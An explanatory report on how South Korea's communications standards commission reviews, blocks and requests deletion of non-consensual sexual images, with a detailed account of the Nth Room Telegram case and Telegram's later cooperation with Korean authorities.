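# South Korea's Digital Sexual Crime Review System and the Nth Room Case

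## What is the Commission, and what can it do about sexual images posted online?

The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC, 방송통신심의위원회) reviewed broadcast and online content in South Korea from 2008 until October 2025, when the Broadcasting Media and Communications Standards Commission (방송미디어통신심의위원회) took over its work. The Commission, under either name, decides whether operators should delete or block online material. Its cases include gambling, drug sales, and sexual images that people film, fabricate or share without the consent of the person shown. A small group of commissioners, the Digital Sexual Crime Review Subcommittee, handles those images.

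This part of the Commission's work became a national concern with the Nth Room case, in which offenders sexually exploited women and minors in chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram between 2018 and 2020. The Commission already had powers over sexual images posted online, but they were, and still are, mostly limited to judging an image and requesting its removal. A separate government regulator issues any binding order.

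### Founding, status and replacement

A law of 29 February 2008 created both the KCSC and the similarly named Korea Communications Commission (KCC), the country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The KCC was a central government agency under the President. The KCSC judged content, and the same law guaranteed its independence.

The President appoints all nine members of the KCSC under the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission*, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the law. The Speaker of the National Assembly recommends three of them after consulting the floor leaders of the parliamentary groups, and the responsible standing committee recommends three more. The law doesn't assign anyone to recommend the remaining three, so the President chooses them. Members serve three-year terms and may serve a second term.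 Current civil servants cannot be members, with exceptions for judges and academics, nor can anyone who worked in the broadcasting or telecommunications business in the previous three years. The KCSC inherited the duties, property and staff of the older Korea Internet Safety Commission, so official review of online content in South Korea began before the KCSC existed.

*Korea Communications Standards Commission*, a short profile by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), calls the Commission an "independent statutory media content regulator". This describes the Commission's power more accurately than the word "civilian", which Human Rights Now, a Japanese rights organisation whose members visited in September 2025, uses for its commissioners and staff. Human Rights Now links their civilian status to freedom of expression, noting that the Commission acts on material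 only after it is published. "Civilian" fits their terms of employment, but the Commission is publicly funded, the President appoints its commissioners, and the law treats commissioners and staff as public officials when criminal penalties are at stake. The Commission must also tell anyone affected by its requests whether they can challenge them in the administrative courts, which would make little sense if the requests were private advice.

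The change of body took effect on 1 October 2025. Human Rights Now gives that date for the Commission's new name, and the regulator's acting chair, Ban Sangkwon, told parliament that the new agency had launched on the first of the month, according to Asia Economy's *[2025 Audit] BMCC* (2025). One statute again covers both bodies, the Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Broadcasting and Media Communications Commission. English names for the new regulator vary. MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025) uses the version in its title and reports that the regulator grew from five members to seven. These seats are separate from the nine on the reviewing Commission. The Commission has gone through periods without commissioners, so they may not have been in place to vote on the legal launch date.

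### What counts as digital sexual crime information

The Commission calls this part of its caseload "digital sexual crime information," a label that also covers related material that identifies victims. *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (박, 2026) reports the Commission's figures for the first half of 2026, which separate illegally filmed material from sexual deepfakes and group everything else together.

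Human Rights Now sets out the main definitions, which come from criminal law. Illegal filming means recording a person's body against their will in a way that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Distributing the images without consent is a separate offence, even if the person shown agreed to be filmed or took the picture themselves. A sexual deepfake is a person's face, body or voice that has been edited, composited or processed into a sexual form against their will.

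A broader rule protects people under 19. The statutory definition of child and youth sexual exploitation material includes "representations that can be obviously perceived as children or youth", as quoted in NCMEC's *Republic of Korea* (2024), a legal questionnaire answered by a Korean law firm. A computer-generated image can therefore qualify even if no real child appears in it. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2015, rejecting the objection that such wording was too vague.

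The Commission can act before any trial, even if no suspect has been identified and the victim has not complained. Its staff told Human Rights Now that they sometimes leave an image alone when nobody could identify the person in it, such as when it shows only a back or part of a body. They also said that deepfakes were not hard to recognise, because a Korean celebrity's face speaks a foreign language, ordinary people look unnatural, or the uploader has labelled the file as a deepfake. Korean police, however, told Human Rights Now that fakes had become too precise to tell from real photographs. Labels and famous faces will still help reviewers, but better software removes the unnatural look, which matters most for recognising deepfakes of private individuals, whose faces reviewers have no reason to know.

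### From a voluntary request to a block

A case usually starts when a victim reports the web address of an image through the Commission's website, telephone line or the chat app KakaoTalk. Foreign nationals can use the same channels, and nobody has to go to the police first. The Commission's own monitors also find material. Staff make a preliminary assessment, after which the Commission can use three tools of increasing force.

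Before any vote by commissioners, staff ask the platform or site operator to take the material down. Refusing this voluntary removal request carries no penalty in itself, for Korean or foreign companies. The Commission told Human Rights Now that operators accept about 97% of its requests, and that domestic operators accept nearly all of those concerning digital sexual crime because ignoring them would bring public condemnation.

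Platforms have a legal reason to comply as well as a reputational one. Since a 2020 amendment, the Telecommunications Business Act has required social networks, video sites and similar services to delete or block illegal sexual images without delay once they learn of them through a report or a deletion request. A platform that deliberately fails to do so faces a penalty of up to 3% of turnover. A Korean platform that has received a "voluntary" request can hardly claim that it did not know about the image. If it doubts whether the image is illegal, it can ask the Commission to decide, and it must act if the Commission finds that it is. Compliance removes the file from that service but not copies elsewhere.

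If the operator refuses or does not respond, the case goes to commissioners, who can send a formal **corrective request for deletion** to the service provider or the manager of the bulletin board. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on the Establishment and Operation* (2018), published by the Korean government's law information centre (국가법령정보센터), sets out the procedure. The recipient must immediately report what it has done. The recipient or the user concerned has 15 days to object, the Commission has another 15 days to rule, and no second objection is possible. The Commission should normally hear the affected person before it decides, but it may skip the hearing in urgent cases, or where a hearing is plainly impracticable and it has no contact details. Anonymous uploads of sexual images will often meet one of those conditions.

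Even this formal decision is a request. If an operator ignores it and the material falls under the types of illegal information listed in the Network Act, the main statute on online services, the Commission may ask the regulator to issue an order. In 2021, Choi described the same steps in *Ministry of Justice Digital Sexual Crime Expert Committee*: a voluntary request, then a corrective request after review, and a deletion order only if the operator still refuses. According to Human Rights Now, the Network Act makes such orders discretionary for most illegal content but mandatory for digital sexual crime. A domestic operator therefore gains little by refusing.

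Staff at the state-run victim support centre told Human Rights Now that foreign companies with offices in South Korea, such as Google and X, fall under the Telecommunications Business Act. Seoul's municipal centre reported that sites with servers abroad have no duty to follow Korean law and that it is hard to get them to cooperate. If a site is anonymous and its server is abroad, Korean authorities have nobody against whom they can enforce a deletion order, so the original file stays online unless the operator or host chooses to remove it.

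**Access blocking.** The Commission then turns to Korean network operators, who stop users in South Korea from reaching the address. Legally, this is another form of corrective request, but it doesn't require the foreign site to agree or even reply. Since February 2019 the operators have used a newer technique that cuts the connection before the content enters the country. In August 2026 the Commission used blocking against sites that make such images, as well as against the images themselves. Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026) reported blocks on 64 sites that generate AI pornography or sexual deepfakes.

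Of the three tools, blocking is the most reliable against an uncooperative foreign site, but it doesn't remove the image. People outside South Korea can still see it, as can anyone inside the country who gets around the block. The Commission therefore combines blocking with deletion requests for services such as Instagram and the adult section of the video site FC2. Its staff estimate that they block about 90% of the material there, but this figure does not show how many originals were deleted. To limit re-uploads, the Commission also gives operators a database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let them recognise a known file when someone posts it again.

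### The review subcommittee

The full Commission holds regular meetings only twice a month, too seldom for images that spread within hours. The founding law lets it delegate some of its work to subcommittees. Under the 2018 decree, the Commission's chair appoints up to five commissioners to each subcommittee, and those members elect their own chair from among themselves. The size of the Digital Sexual Crime Review Subcommittee, within that limit, depends on the Commission's chair and on how many commissioners are in office.

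A majority of the full Commission's current members, not counting vacant seats, must be present, and a majority of those present must agree. The decree leaves subcommittee procedure to the Commission's internal rules. Human Rights Now reports that digital sexual crime cases are reviewed almost every day. Commissioners can also decide these cases without meeting in person, and a February 2026 amendment extended this procedure to eight other kinds of urgent content (Digital Policy Alert, *Amendment to Act on the Establishment and Operation*, 2026). The Commission announced a dedicated electronic review unit that August (박, *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 ‘전자심의’ 전담 조직 만든다*, 2026).

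The 2008 law groups the nine commissioners in threes according to who recommends them. Human Rights Now describes them as three experts each in broadcasting, communications and digital crime, but the law sets no such quota. Whether the Commission has expertise in sexual crime therefore depends on whom the politicians recommend.

The Commission set up a digital sexual crime bureau in 2019, before the Nth Room case became national news in 2020. The bureau is a staff unit that takes reports, prepares cases and contacts operators. Its founding date does not establish when commissioners first sat as a separate subcommittee.

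### Police, regulator and victim support centre

The police are responsible for finding offenders, and the Commission passes them contact details and other leads. In 2021, as Choi reported, investigators who came across a victim's video had no legal basis for asking a platform to delete it and had to go through the Commission. A Ministry of Justice expert committee recommended letting officers contact platform operators directly, because videos kept circulating while the paperwork was being processed. The law on the protection of children and youth now requires police to request, without delay, that exploitation material be deleted or blocked.

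The regulator, which was the KCC until October 2025 and has been its successor since, issues binding orders. Human Rights Now attributes both these orders and the turnover-based penalty to the Commission. But under the 2008 law, the regulator clearly issues the orders, based on the Commission's decisions, and it very probably imposes the penalty too. The regulator also publishes the platforms' transparency reports. 박 (2026), in *지난해 성착취물 불법동영상 14만건 삭제됐다*, reported that Naver, Google, Kakao and other companies deleted or blocked a total of about 140,000 illegal items in 2025. This figure counts the companies' removals, not the Commission's decisions.

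The victim support centre offers counselling to people whose images have been posted and helps them get the images deleted. It opened in 2018 inside the state-funded Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea. Victims can apply, as can their spouses, parents, children, siblings or representatives. The centre searches about 310 sites for matching footage and asks operators to delete it. When it writes to foreign sites, it attaches a document certifying that the images are illegal. Its requests trigger the same duty to delete under the Telecommunications Business Act, so a victim can get an image removed from a Korean platform without a Commission vote. The centre cannot have a web address blocked on its own authority.

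### Caseload from 2018 to 2020

The Commission reviewed 17,486 cases of digital sexual crime information in 2018, 25,992 in 2019 and 35,603 in 2020, according to figures that Choi attributes to the Commission. The number rose 49% in the first year and 37% in the second. Some of the increase may be due to the new bureau that opened in 2019, since more staff can find and process more material. The figures are not a count of victims, because one video may generate a separate case at each address where it appears. Prosecutors recorded 5,168 illegal filming offences in 2020, about a seventh of the number of reviews.

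Nearly half of the two-year increase had come by the end of 2019, before the arrests of 2020 made the Nth Room case a national scandal.

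## What did the Nth Room case expose, and how has Telegram responded?

The abuse behind those arrests began in late 2018, when Moon Hyung-wook, who called himself "God God", opened eight numbered group chats on Telegram. The case takes its name from the numbering. *Tech Companies Sit on Sidelines While Korean Children Are Drawn Into Digital* (Jang, 2022) describes how Moon found his victims on Twitter. He told them that their private photos had leaked and sent a link that collected their personal details when they opened it. He then used those details to force them to send him sexual images.

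Cho Joo-bin, who called himself "Baksa" ("Doctor"), copied the scheme in 2019 and lured victims with fake job offers. His customers paid in cryptocurrency, with entry costing about $200 for the cheapest room and $1,500 or more for the most expensive. At least 103 victims were confirmed, including 26 minors. Jang counts at least 260,000 users, but this figure adds up the accounts in each room. The estimate falls to about 60,000 after allowing for people who joined several rooms. By November 2021 the Supreme Court had finalised prison sentences of 34 years for Moon and 42 for Cho.

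Two university students working as Team Flame began investigating the rooms in July 2019, and a Korean newspaper, the Electronic Times, reported on them that August. The case became a national scandal only in March 2020, when police arrested Cho and more than two million people signed a petition asking the government to name him. Police arrested Moon in May.

Rooms like these were hard for the Commission to deal with because it works from reports and web addresses. Nobody could enter without an invitation link, many rooms charged a fee, and Cho demanded photo identification from buyers. The organisers regularly deleted rooms and opened new ones. They advertised the links in closed Facebook groups and distributed many of the videos through Google Drive, Mega and Dropbox, so those files could outlast any chat that Telegram deleted. Offenders apparently knew roughly how far the Korean authorities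 could reach. According to Team Flame, they warned each other not to use Korean cloud services.

### The action against 133 chats

The Commission stepped up its monitoring of Telegram in mid-January 2020, five months after the first newspaper report on the rooms and two months before Cho's arrest. Koo reported on 21 February, in *KCSC Deletes 133 Telegram Group Chats*, that staff had identified 133 chats distributing digital sexual crime information and had sent Telegram voluntary removal requests on 20 occasions. Telegram deleted 87 of the chats. The other 46 went to the review subcommittee, which held 11 emergency meetings between 26 January and 20 February and decided to block access to them.

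The title of Koo's article overstates the result, since a third of the chats stayed online. The Asia Business Daily's *Despite Experiencing the 'N번방' Case, 방심위 Failed to Seek Cooperation from Telegram* reports that Telegram deleted 63.5% of the chats, but 87 out of 133 is 65.4%.

Some chats had up to 20,000 members, who shared around 10,000 items. Members of some chats also posted victims' names, contact details and identity cards. Several chat names referred to hidden-camera footage or pornography, which suggests that the Commission was mostly finding a wider trade in such images rather than Moon's and Cho's own rooms, which were much better hidden.

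Other foreign platforms complied more often than Telegram. In the first quarter of 2020, Google, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram acted on 6,982 of 8,288 voluntary requests, or 84%, according to Koo, in *16% of Illegal and Harmful Information on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, etc*. Twitter had the lowest rate, at 74.4%. These requests also covered COVID-19 rumours and distorted accounts of the 1980 May 18 Democratic Movement. Platforms have more reason to leave up such material than sexual images shared without consent, so Telegram was probably even further behind on sexual material alone.

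### What blocking a chat does and does not stop

In 2019, Korean network operators adopted a blocking technique that relies on the server name a browser sends unencrypted when it opens a secure connection. *South Korea's New Tool for Filtering Illegal Internet Content* (2019), an analysis from the US think tank New America, notes that some virtual private networks and the Tor browser get around this.

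Individual Telegram chats are also difficult to block by server name, which identifies a site but not a page on it. Telegram's invitation links share the same server name, so filtering by that name alone would block either all of them or none. It is unclear how operators singled out 46 chats.

At best, this kind of block stops people in South Korea from opening the link and joining the chat. The chat itself continues, and existing members very probably kept their access because they read it in Telegram's app, which does not need the link once they have joined. A block also does not affect files that members have already saved or copied to a cloud service.

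In 2024 a Commission representative said that many deepfake distributors close their rooms or move to "shelters" before a block takes effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram Access Block Measures Remain Limited to Dozens Over Several Years*. Lim's *Assemblyman Byeon Jae-il* reported a lawmaker's complaint that operators of blocked websites also evade blocks by changing their web address.

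The Commission could in theory ask network operators to block Telegram, but its approach makes that unlikely. To keep regulation minimal, it reviews individual posts first and considers blocking a whole site only after weighing the site's purpose, structure and share of illegal posts, The Asia Business Daily reported. Telegram had about 3 million active users in South Korea by June 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rampant Sexual Exploitation and Drug Crimes on 'Telegram'... User Numbers Actually Increasing*. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with these crimes.

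### Did Telegram ignore the Korean authorities?

The 87 deleted chats are the main evidence that Telegram responded to South Korea before 2024, contrary to many accounts of the case. Kim reports in *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request* that the Commission had been asking Telegram to delete material since 2019. According to Kim, Telegram complied but never wrote back to confirm, so staff had to check by hand whether the content was gone.

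It is too generous to say that Telegram "complied" in early 2020, when 46 chats stayed up. The 87 chats counted as deleted may also include some that Telegram did not remove. Organisers often closed rooms to avoid attention, and if staff judged success by whether a chat had disappeared, they could not easily tell these closures from deletions by Telegram. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on Telegram's deletions. Still, it is hard to believe that organisers closed all 87 themselves within a few weeks, and the Commission attributed the deletions to Telegram.

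The claim is much better supported for correspondence and user data. Jang reports that Telegram ignored seven government requests for data on the Nth Room case from October 2020 onwards. According to The Korea Times' *Telegram vows to delete deepfakes targeting Koreans*, a team director at the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea, which houses the victim support centre, said that Telegram had answered none of its inquiries since the director started there in April 2018. As late as June 2024, a police official said that Telegram did not cooperate with investigations. Telegram thus removed some material on request but did not reply to officials or give police the names of suspects.

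### Why blocking outnumbered deletion

In September 2020 the lawmaker Heo Eun-ah published the Commission's results for 2018 to August 2020. Koo's *Rep. Heo Eun-ah* reports that the Commission had reviewed 68,172 cases of digital sexual crime information and acted on 67,939 of them. The material was deleted at the source in only 148 cases, or 0.2% of those reviewed. In the other 67,791 it was blocked, a measure Heo called a stopgap.

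Server location explains almost all of the split. All 148 deletions involved Korean servers, and the Commission told Heo that a very high proportion of this material is hosted overseas, beyond the reach of Korean law. Offenders' preference for foreign services partly explains why so much of it is there.

The 0.2% figure leaves out voluntary removals, which never reach commissioners, so it does not measure how many images came down. Koo reports in *Over 10,000 Cases of 'n번방' Similar Digital Sex Crimes This Year Alone* that commissioners' decisions led to 5,224 blocks and 2 deletions in January and February 2020. By 24 March, Koo adds, the Commission had also sent overseas operators 7,310 voluntary requests about sexual material, compared with 10,119 in the whole of 2019. Platforms granted many of these requests, including the 87 for Telegram chats, and none of those removals appears among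 the 148. The count would also have missed images that Korean sites deleted when staff first asked. Heo was right that formal review hardly ever removed an original, but the Commission's informal requests removed far more.

### The late request for cooperation

The Commission keeps a list of foreign platforms that have agreed to cooperate on corrective requests. In January 2020 it consisted of Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X, then called Twitter. TikTok, Tumblr, Pinterest, Medium, Wix and Wattpad joined later, bringing the total to 11 after October 2022. Their average compliance rate over five years was 88.46%, according to The Asia Business Daily. Platforms do not report their results consistently, so the Commission itself checks what they have done.

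The Commission first asked Telegram to join in October 2022, after setting up a division for international cooperation, but Telegram did not reply. The Nth Room case had begun to attract wide coverage almost three years earlier.

Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who obtained these details in 2024, said that the government had taken five years "just to find Telegram's email address". The Commission replied that, separately from corrective requests, it had been asking Telegram to remove material voluntarily before review, and pointed to the 133 chats. This reply answers the charge of inactivity, and Lee's remark cannot be literally true if staff were sending requests in 2019 and 2020. But it doesn't explain why the Commission took so long to seek a standing arrangement. The Commission would have lost little by asking earlier, though Telegram might still have ignored the request, as it did when the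 request came.

Formal requests concerning Telegram remained few throughout this period. The Asia Business Daily reports the totals for digital sexual crime information. The Commission separately gave the lawmaker Kim Nam-hee figures on how many sexual deepfakes it blocked on Telegram and on X.

| Period | Corrective requests, Telegram | Deepfake blocks, Telegram | Deepfake blocks, X |
|---|---|---|---|
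| 2021 | 28 | – | – |
| 2022 | 59 | 13 | 484 |
| 2023 | 161 | 38 | 354 |
| January–July 2024 | 78 | 34 | 171 |

The 28 requests in all of 2021 are fewer than the 46 chats that commissioners blocked in under four weeks in early 2020. Part of the drop may be because offenders moved elsewhere. Jang writes that the trade shifted to the chat service Discord after the arrests. Rooms often disappeared before the Commission could act, so the low numbers do not mean that Telegram had little illegal material. Nobody has confirmed how many of the originals Telegram deleted. If the Commission followed its usual practice for foreign material, most of these requests asked Korean network operators to block access and would not have led to a deletion.

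### September 2024

In August 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes of Korean women on Telegram caused a second national scandal. Police opened a preliminary investigation into whether the company had abetted the crimes. On 24 August, French authorities arrested Telegram's founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, over illegal activity on the platform.

On Sunday 1 September the Commission asked Telegram to urgently delete 25 deepfake videos. Telegram's East Asia representative confirmed by email on the Tuesday that they were gone. The company also apologised for what The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea* (2024) calls "miscommunication", and provided an email address solely for the Commission. In the same message, Kim reports, Telegram said it had been following the Commission's requests diligently and had learned of South Korea's difficulties only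 through the media. Its claim about learning through the media is hard to reconcile with 20 rounds of requests in early 2020 and an unanswered approach in 2022.

Between 3 and 25 September the Commission asked Telegram to remove 148 videos, and Telegram deleted all of them. (The match with the 148 deletions of 2018–2020 is a coincidence.) According to The Asia Business Daily's *Changed Telegram Meets with Korea Communications Standards Commission*, Telegram now reported each result immediately, so staff no longer had to guess. The 100% removal rate is encouraging next to the 65.4% of 2020, but the comparison is imperfect because the 2020 figure counts whole chats rather than individual videos, and Telegram was under intense scrutiny in those three weeks.

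The Commission and Telegram met on 27 and 28 September, the first time Telegram had met a South Korean government agency in person. The Commission would not say where they met or whom Telegram sent. Telegram promised "zero tolerance" of illegal content, an additional hotline and regular working-level talks. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the promise also covered prostitution, drugs and gambling. In December the Commission added Telegram as the twelfth platform on its list of partners, according to The Korea Times' *Korea puts Telegram on list of partners in responding to illicit content* (2024).

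From early October, the director at the Women's Human Rights Institute noticed that chat rooms were vanishing one or two days after a report, though Telegram still ignored specific questions. The director thought that Durov's arrest might have been the reason. This fits the timing and the fact that Telegram also changed its behaviour outside South Korea. Internet Watch Foundation's *Telegram joins IWF in child sexual abuse imagery crackdown* (2024) announced that in December 2024 Telegram had joined the foundation, a British organisation that helps platforms find and remove such imagery. The Korean police investigation and public anger came at almost the same time as the arrest, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

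### The regulator and the police

Telegram was less forthcoming with the regulator, which was then the KCC. In September and October 2024, while Telegram was deleting everything the Commission asked it to, it missed the deadlines for two KCC requests for information. The KCC wanted to know whether Telegram was large enough to be required to appoint a youth protection officer, an executive responsible for protecting minors.

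The KCC then commissioned its own estimate, which put Telegram's daily users in South Korea above 100,000, the legal threshold. On 7 November it notified Telegram that the duty applied. Telegram agreed two days later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram "Designate a Youth Protection Officer*, and answered a test message to its new hotline address within four hours. Kim Wooseok, the KCC official in charge, thought Telegram had ignored the earlier letters because they were only requests for cooperation, whereas this one was based on a legal obligation.

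His explanation is plausible, and it bears on an earlier criticism of the "Nth Room prevention" amendments, which tightened platforms' duties. In May 2020, critics said the amendments would burden Korean companies such as Kakao and miss Telegram, Jo reported in *Telegram Can't Be Caught, Only Slapping KakaoTalk... Controversial 'n-Banbang Prevention Law'*. Telegram's answer suggests that Korean law can influence a company without an office in the country. But appointing an officer takes little effort, and the KCC gave no further details about the officer's identity, according to Bernama's *Telegram Appoints Child Protection Officer To Tackle Exploitative Materials* (2024).

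Cooperation with the police has probably mattered more for finding offenders. Choi (2025), in *Telegram increases cooperation with Korean police in criminal investigations*, reports police figures showing that Telegram had responded to more than 95% of their data requests since October 2024. It had handed over more than 1,000 sets of user data, including subscriber details and IP address logs. Telegram first checks each request against its own policies and international law, so not every response includes data. Even so, this was a large change from June 2024. In May 2025, police in South Gyeongsang Province worked with Telegram and went undercover to arrest 24 people, including a high school student who had made and shared deepfakes. Some experts expect offenders to move to other encrypted apps, such as Signal, Viber and SimpleX.

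### Telegram's position in late 2026

On 12 October 2026, Sandeep Yadav, Telegram's head of operations and compliance, answered questions at a parliamentary audit of the regulator. 박 reports that Yadav described an AI system for detecting sexual exploitation material and a 24-hour help desk for Korean regulators and police. Telegram handles requests for user data separately from deletion requests, and aims to respond to data requests within 2 to 10 hours. Yadav gave no comparable time for deletions, which matter more to a victim whose images are spreading.

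Yadav also said that Telegram had an agent in South Korea whom the authorities could contact. In November 2024, the KCC was still considering whether it could require Telegram to have one. Yadav told lawmakers that exploitation material on Telegram was decreasing and that the company aimed to block all of it, but gave no figures for the decrease.

Telegram is very likely still on the Commission's list of cooperating platforms. In September 2026 the Commission wrote to 12 overseas operators that receive its corrective requests, asking them to protect victims' information. 박 names only Google, Meta, X and TikTok, but the December 2024 list, which included Telegram, also had 12 entries. Those entries were services, with Google listed separately from YouTube and Facebook from Instagram, so they represented only about ten companies. The 12 operators may therefore be the same services, loosely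 described as operators, or the list may have grown slightly.

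## How was review made faster after the case, and with what staff?

When a website does not remove a sexual image voluntarily, commissioners now usually decide the case in a daily online vote. The Commission aims to get each image deleted or blocked within 24 hours. It began building this review system before the Nth Room case became a national scandal in March 2020. It had set up a specialised bureau in 2019, and its staff were already asking foreign platforms to remove images. Round-the-clock reporting, new legal duties for platforms and wider use of online votes came later.

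### From report to block

A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a foreign website can report the address at any hour, online or through the Commission's hotline, 1377. 박 reports that since 31 August 2026 a single team has handled such cases from the first report to the emergency response. Several units previously shared this work, so cases passed between them.

The Commission needs a record of the page because the image may move or disappear before commissioners see it. When the Commission's monitoring software finds an image, it takes a screenshot and stores it for the review system, according to the technology news site DigitalToday. When a victim reports an image, staff presumably capture the page themselves.

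Staff then ask the website to delete the image voluntarily. In spring 2026 the Commission resolved 47,165 of 69,126 cases (68%) through voluntary removal, mostly by working with foreign operators. Between 2016 and February 2020, foreign operators voluntarily deleted only 32% of the material that the Commission reviewed, according to *KCSC Plans Visit to Overseas SNS Headquarters* (Koo, 2020). The two figures are not fully comparable, since the 2026 cases had piled up while the Commission had no subcommittee to vote on them. But if the rise is real, voluntary removal has probably saved more time than online voting, because these cases need no vote.

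If the website refuses or does not reply, the case goes to the review subcommittee. Its members vote online once a day, including on public holidays. In spring 2026 they handled about 900 cases a day. Even if they spent eight hours a day on this, they would have had about 32 seconds per case, so they must rely heavily on the staff's preliminary assessment.

If they agree that the image is illegal, the Commission sends a corrective request. If a foreign site is uncooperative, the request is for Korean network operators to block access. The operators report back, and staff check the result.

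The 24-hour target covers both the vote and the deletion or block. An image that arrives just after one day's vote may not be voted on for almost 24 hours, which leaves network operators little time to act. In that case, quick voluntary removal offers the best chance of meeting the target.

The subcommittee still discusses some cases in person, and held two such meetings in five weeks in spring 2026 alongside its daily votes. It is unclear which images it discussed there, but cases where commissioners doubt that anyone could identify the person shown would be likely candidates.

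### When electronic review and the 24-hour target began

The founding law did not originally provide for online votes. The 2015 text published by KLRI sets the quorum for meetings but doesn't mention remote voting. The 2018 enforcement decree lets the Commission write its own rules for subcommittees, which may have let it allow online votes there.

Cha's *'Controversy over Delayed Launch'* reported in January 2022 that the Commission planned to expand "urgent electronic reviews" to illegal gambling and drugs, so it must already have been using them for other content. KLRI lists several amendments to the law between 2015 and 2022. The one that took effect on 10 December 2019 plausibly introduced electronic review, because the Commission opened its digital sexual crime bureau that year, but the exact date is uncertain. If so, parliament approved electronic review shortly before the Nth Room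 scandal, not in response to it.

Online votes were probably not yet routine at that point. In early 2020, the subcommittee called 11 emergency meetings in under four weeks to deal with Telegram chats, which it would hardly have needed if its members were already voting online every day. Online voting clearly had a legal basis by February 2026, when parliament amended the same law to cover eight more kinds of content. The Commission had waited four years for the extension to gambling and drugs.

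The start of the 24-hour target is also hard to date, partly because the Commission uses "24-hour" for both a review system that runs continuously and a deadline for getting an image deleted or blocked.

On the available evidence, the continuous system is the older of the two. Cha reported in *'Late Start' 5th Broadcasting Communications Deliberation Committee Resolves Backlog* that new commissioners "reactivated" it in August 2021, after political disagreements had left the Commission without members for more than six months. It must therefore have existed by early 2021. The subcommittee met 17 times between 10 and 31 August, about once per working day, and reviewed around 500 cases a day, so "continuous" did not mean that commissioners sat through the night.

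The Commission explicitly promised deletion or blocking within 24 hours in August 2024, though it may have worked towards that deadline earlier. It still needs commissioners, even with the deadline and the online system. It had to restart continuous review in April 2026, when it formed a new subcommittee after another gap.

### The bureau and its foreign contacts

An AFP photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows the Commission's office for finding and removing sexual videos on 8 November 2019, four months before police arrested Cho. Koo reports that Commission staff visited Tumblr in 2018 and Google's headquarters in 2019 to ask for deletions. They thought meeting in person worked better than letters or video conferences for getting an original deleted. As of April 2020, they also planned to visit Discord once the pandemic eased.

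These trips did not give the Commission a permanent unit for dealing with foreign companies. It announced an international cooperation team in January 2022, almost two years after Cho's arrest. The team was in place by that October, when the Commission asked Telegram for a standing arrangement. In August 2026 the Commission moved all its work with foreign agencies and companies into one International Cooperation Centre.

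Staff numbers are much harder to establish than dates. The Commission has mostly described its expansions as new units or multiples of existing staff. Keeping a single desk open at all hours takes more than four full-time workers on 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

### The measures of August 2024

Police recorded 180 sexual crimes involving deepfakes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, according to Human Rights Now (2026). On 28 August 2024, as public anger over deepfakes on Telegram grew, the Commission's chair, Ryu Hee-rim, announced a set of emergency measures. Asia Economy's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7"* lists them:

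- counsellors would take reports of deepfakes 24 hours a day, all year round;
- the Commission would more than double the number of staff monitoring Telegram and other large social networks;
- it would use electronic review to get images deleted or blocked within 24 hours, and refer malicious distributors to the police immediately;
- it would form a council with Korean portals and with Telegram, Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube.

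The reporting service was the easiest to start because the Commission already had a hotline and had put a banner for deepfake reports on its homepage the day before.

Hiring more monitors required money. On 5 September, Shin Young-gyu, a director at the KCC, the regulator, told a parliamentary forum that the Commission did not have enough monitoring staff and that doubling them would allow prompt processing, according to Asia Economy's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms*. In November, the government promised more monitoring staff and a bigger budget in a government-wide plan, but the official presenting it listed "budget securing" among the tasks still to do, Asia Economy's *Platforms Face Fines for Failing to Block Distribution of Deepfake Crime Content* reports.

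The KCC's 2025 budget for protecting internet users, which pays for a separate call centre for victims of online harm, fell from 1.15 billion won to 921 million won (about $690,000), according to a report that autumn, Daum News' *Call center for digital crimes hit with 20% budget cut* (2024). This was not the Commission's money, so the cut does not prove that the Commission failed to hire its monitors, and it is unclear whether it hired them. Even if it did hire them, the shortage probably continued, since in May 2026 the Commission described its monitoring software as a way to make up for limited staff, and in August it said it would seek more staff.

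The Commission made direct contact with Telegram, the company that mattered most at the time, but did not achieve a standing council of all the major platforms. Lee Dong-su, who headed the digital sexual crime bureau, told the September forum that the Commission would meet global platforms the following month and was preparing letters to 11 of them. The Commission met Telegram that September and set up a hotline with it, but the November plan still described consultation channels with other platforms as something to establish.

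### What the 2020 laws require of platforms

The "Nth Room prevention" laws of 2020 gave companies part of the work. Parliament amended the Telecommunications Business Act and the Network Act, and the companies covered must delete illegal images once they know about them, take technical measures against illegal footage, appoint someone responsible for preventing its distribution, and file a yearly transparency report. The amendments were part of a wider package that also made possessing illegal sexual footage punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, as Asia Economy's *[The Editors' Verdict] Evaluation of Digital Sex Crime Legislation and Platform Liability* noted at the time.

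Technical filtering measures are meant to stop known footage from reappearing. A platform can check each upload against the Commission's hash database. Human Rights Now explains that a simple hash changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly. A cropped or compressed copy would get through unless the platform uses a more tolerant method, and no database can match a newly made image.

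Platforms reported blocking more than one million uploads in 2025, about seven times the number of items they removed after reports. Both totals are self-reported, but they suggest that filtering stops a great deal of repeated material. At the September 2024 forum, the law professor Lee Hae-won argued that platforms should look for sexual images themselves instead of waiting for victims to report them. Hash filtering detects only images already in the database.

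The duty to file transparency reports covers social networks, online communities, chat services, personal broadcasting and search portals with at least 1 billion won in revenue or 100,000 daily users. It also covers "webhards", Korean services for storing and sharing large files. In 2026, 83 companies filed transparency reports for 2025. Each company must state how many reports it received, what it did about them, what it did to prevent distribution, and how it trained the person in charge. In November 2024 the government planned a new fine for incomplete or false transparency reports, which suggests that existing penalties did not cover them well.

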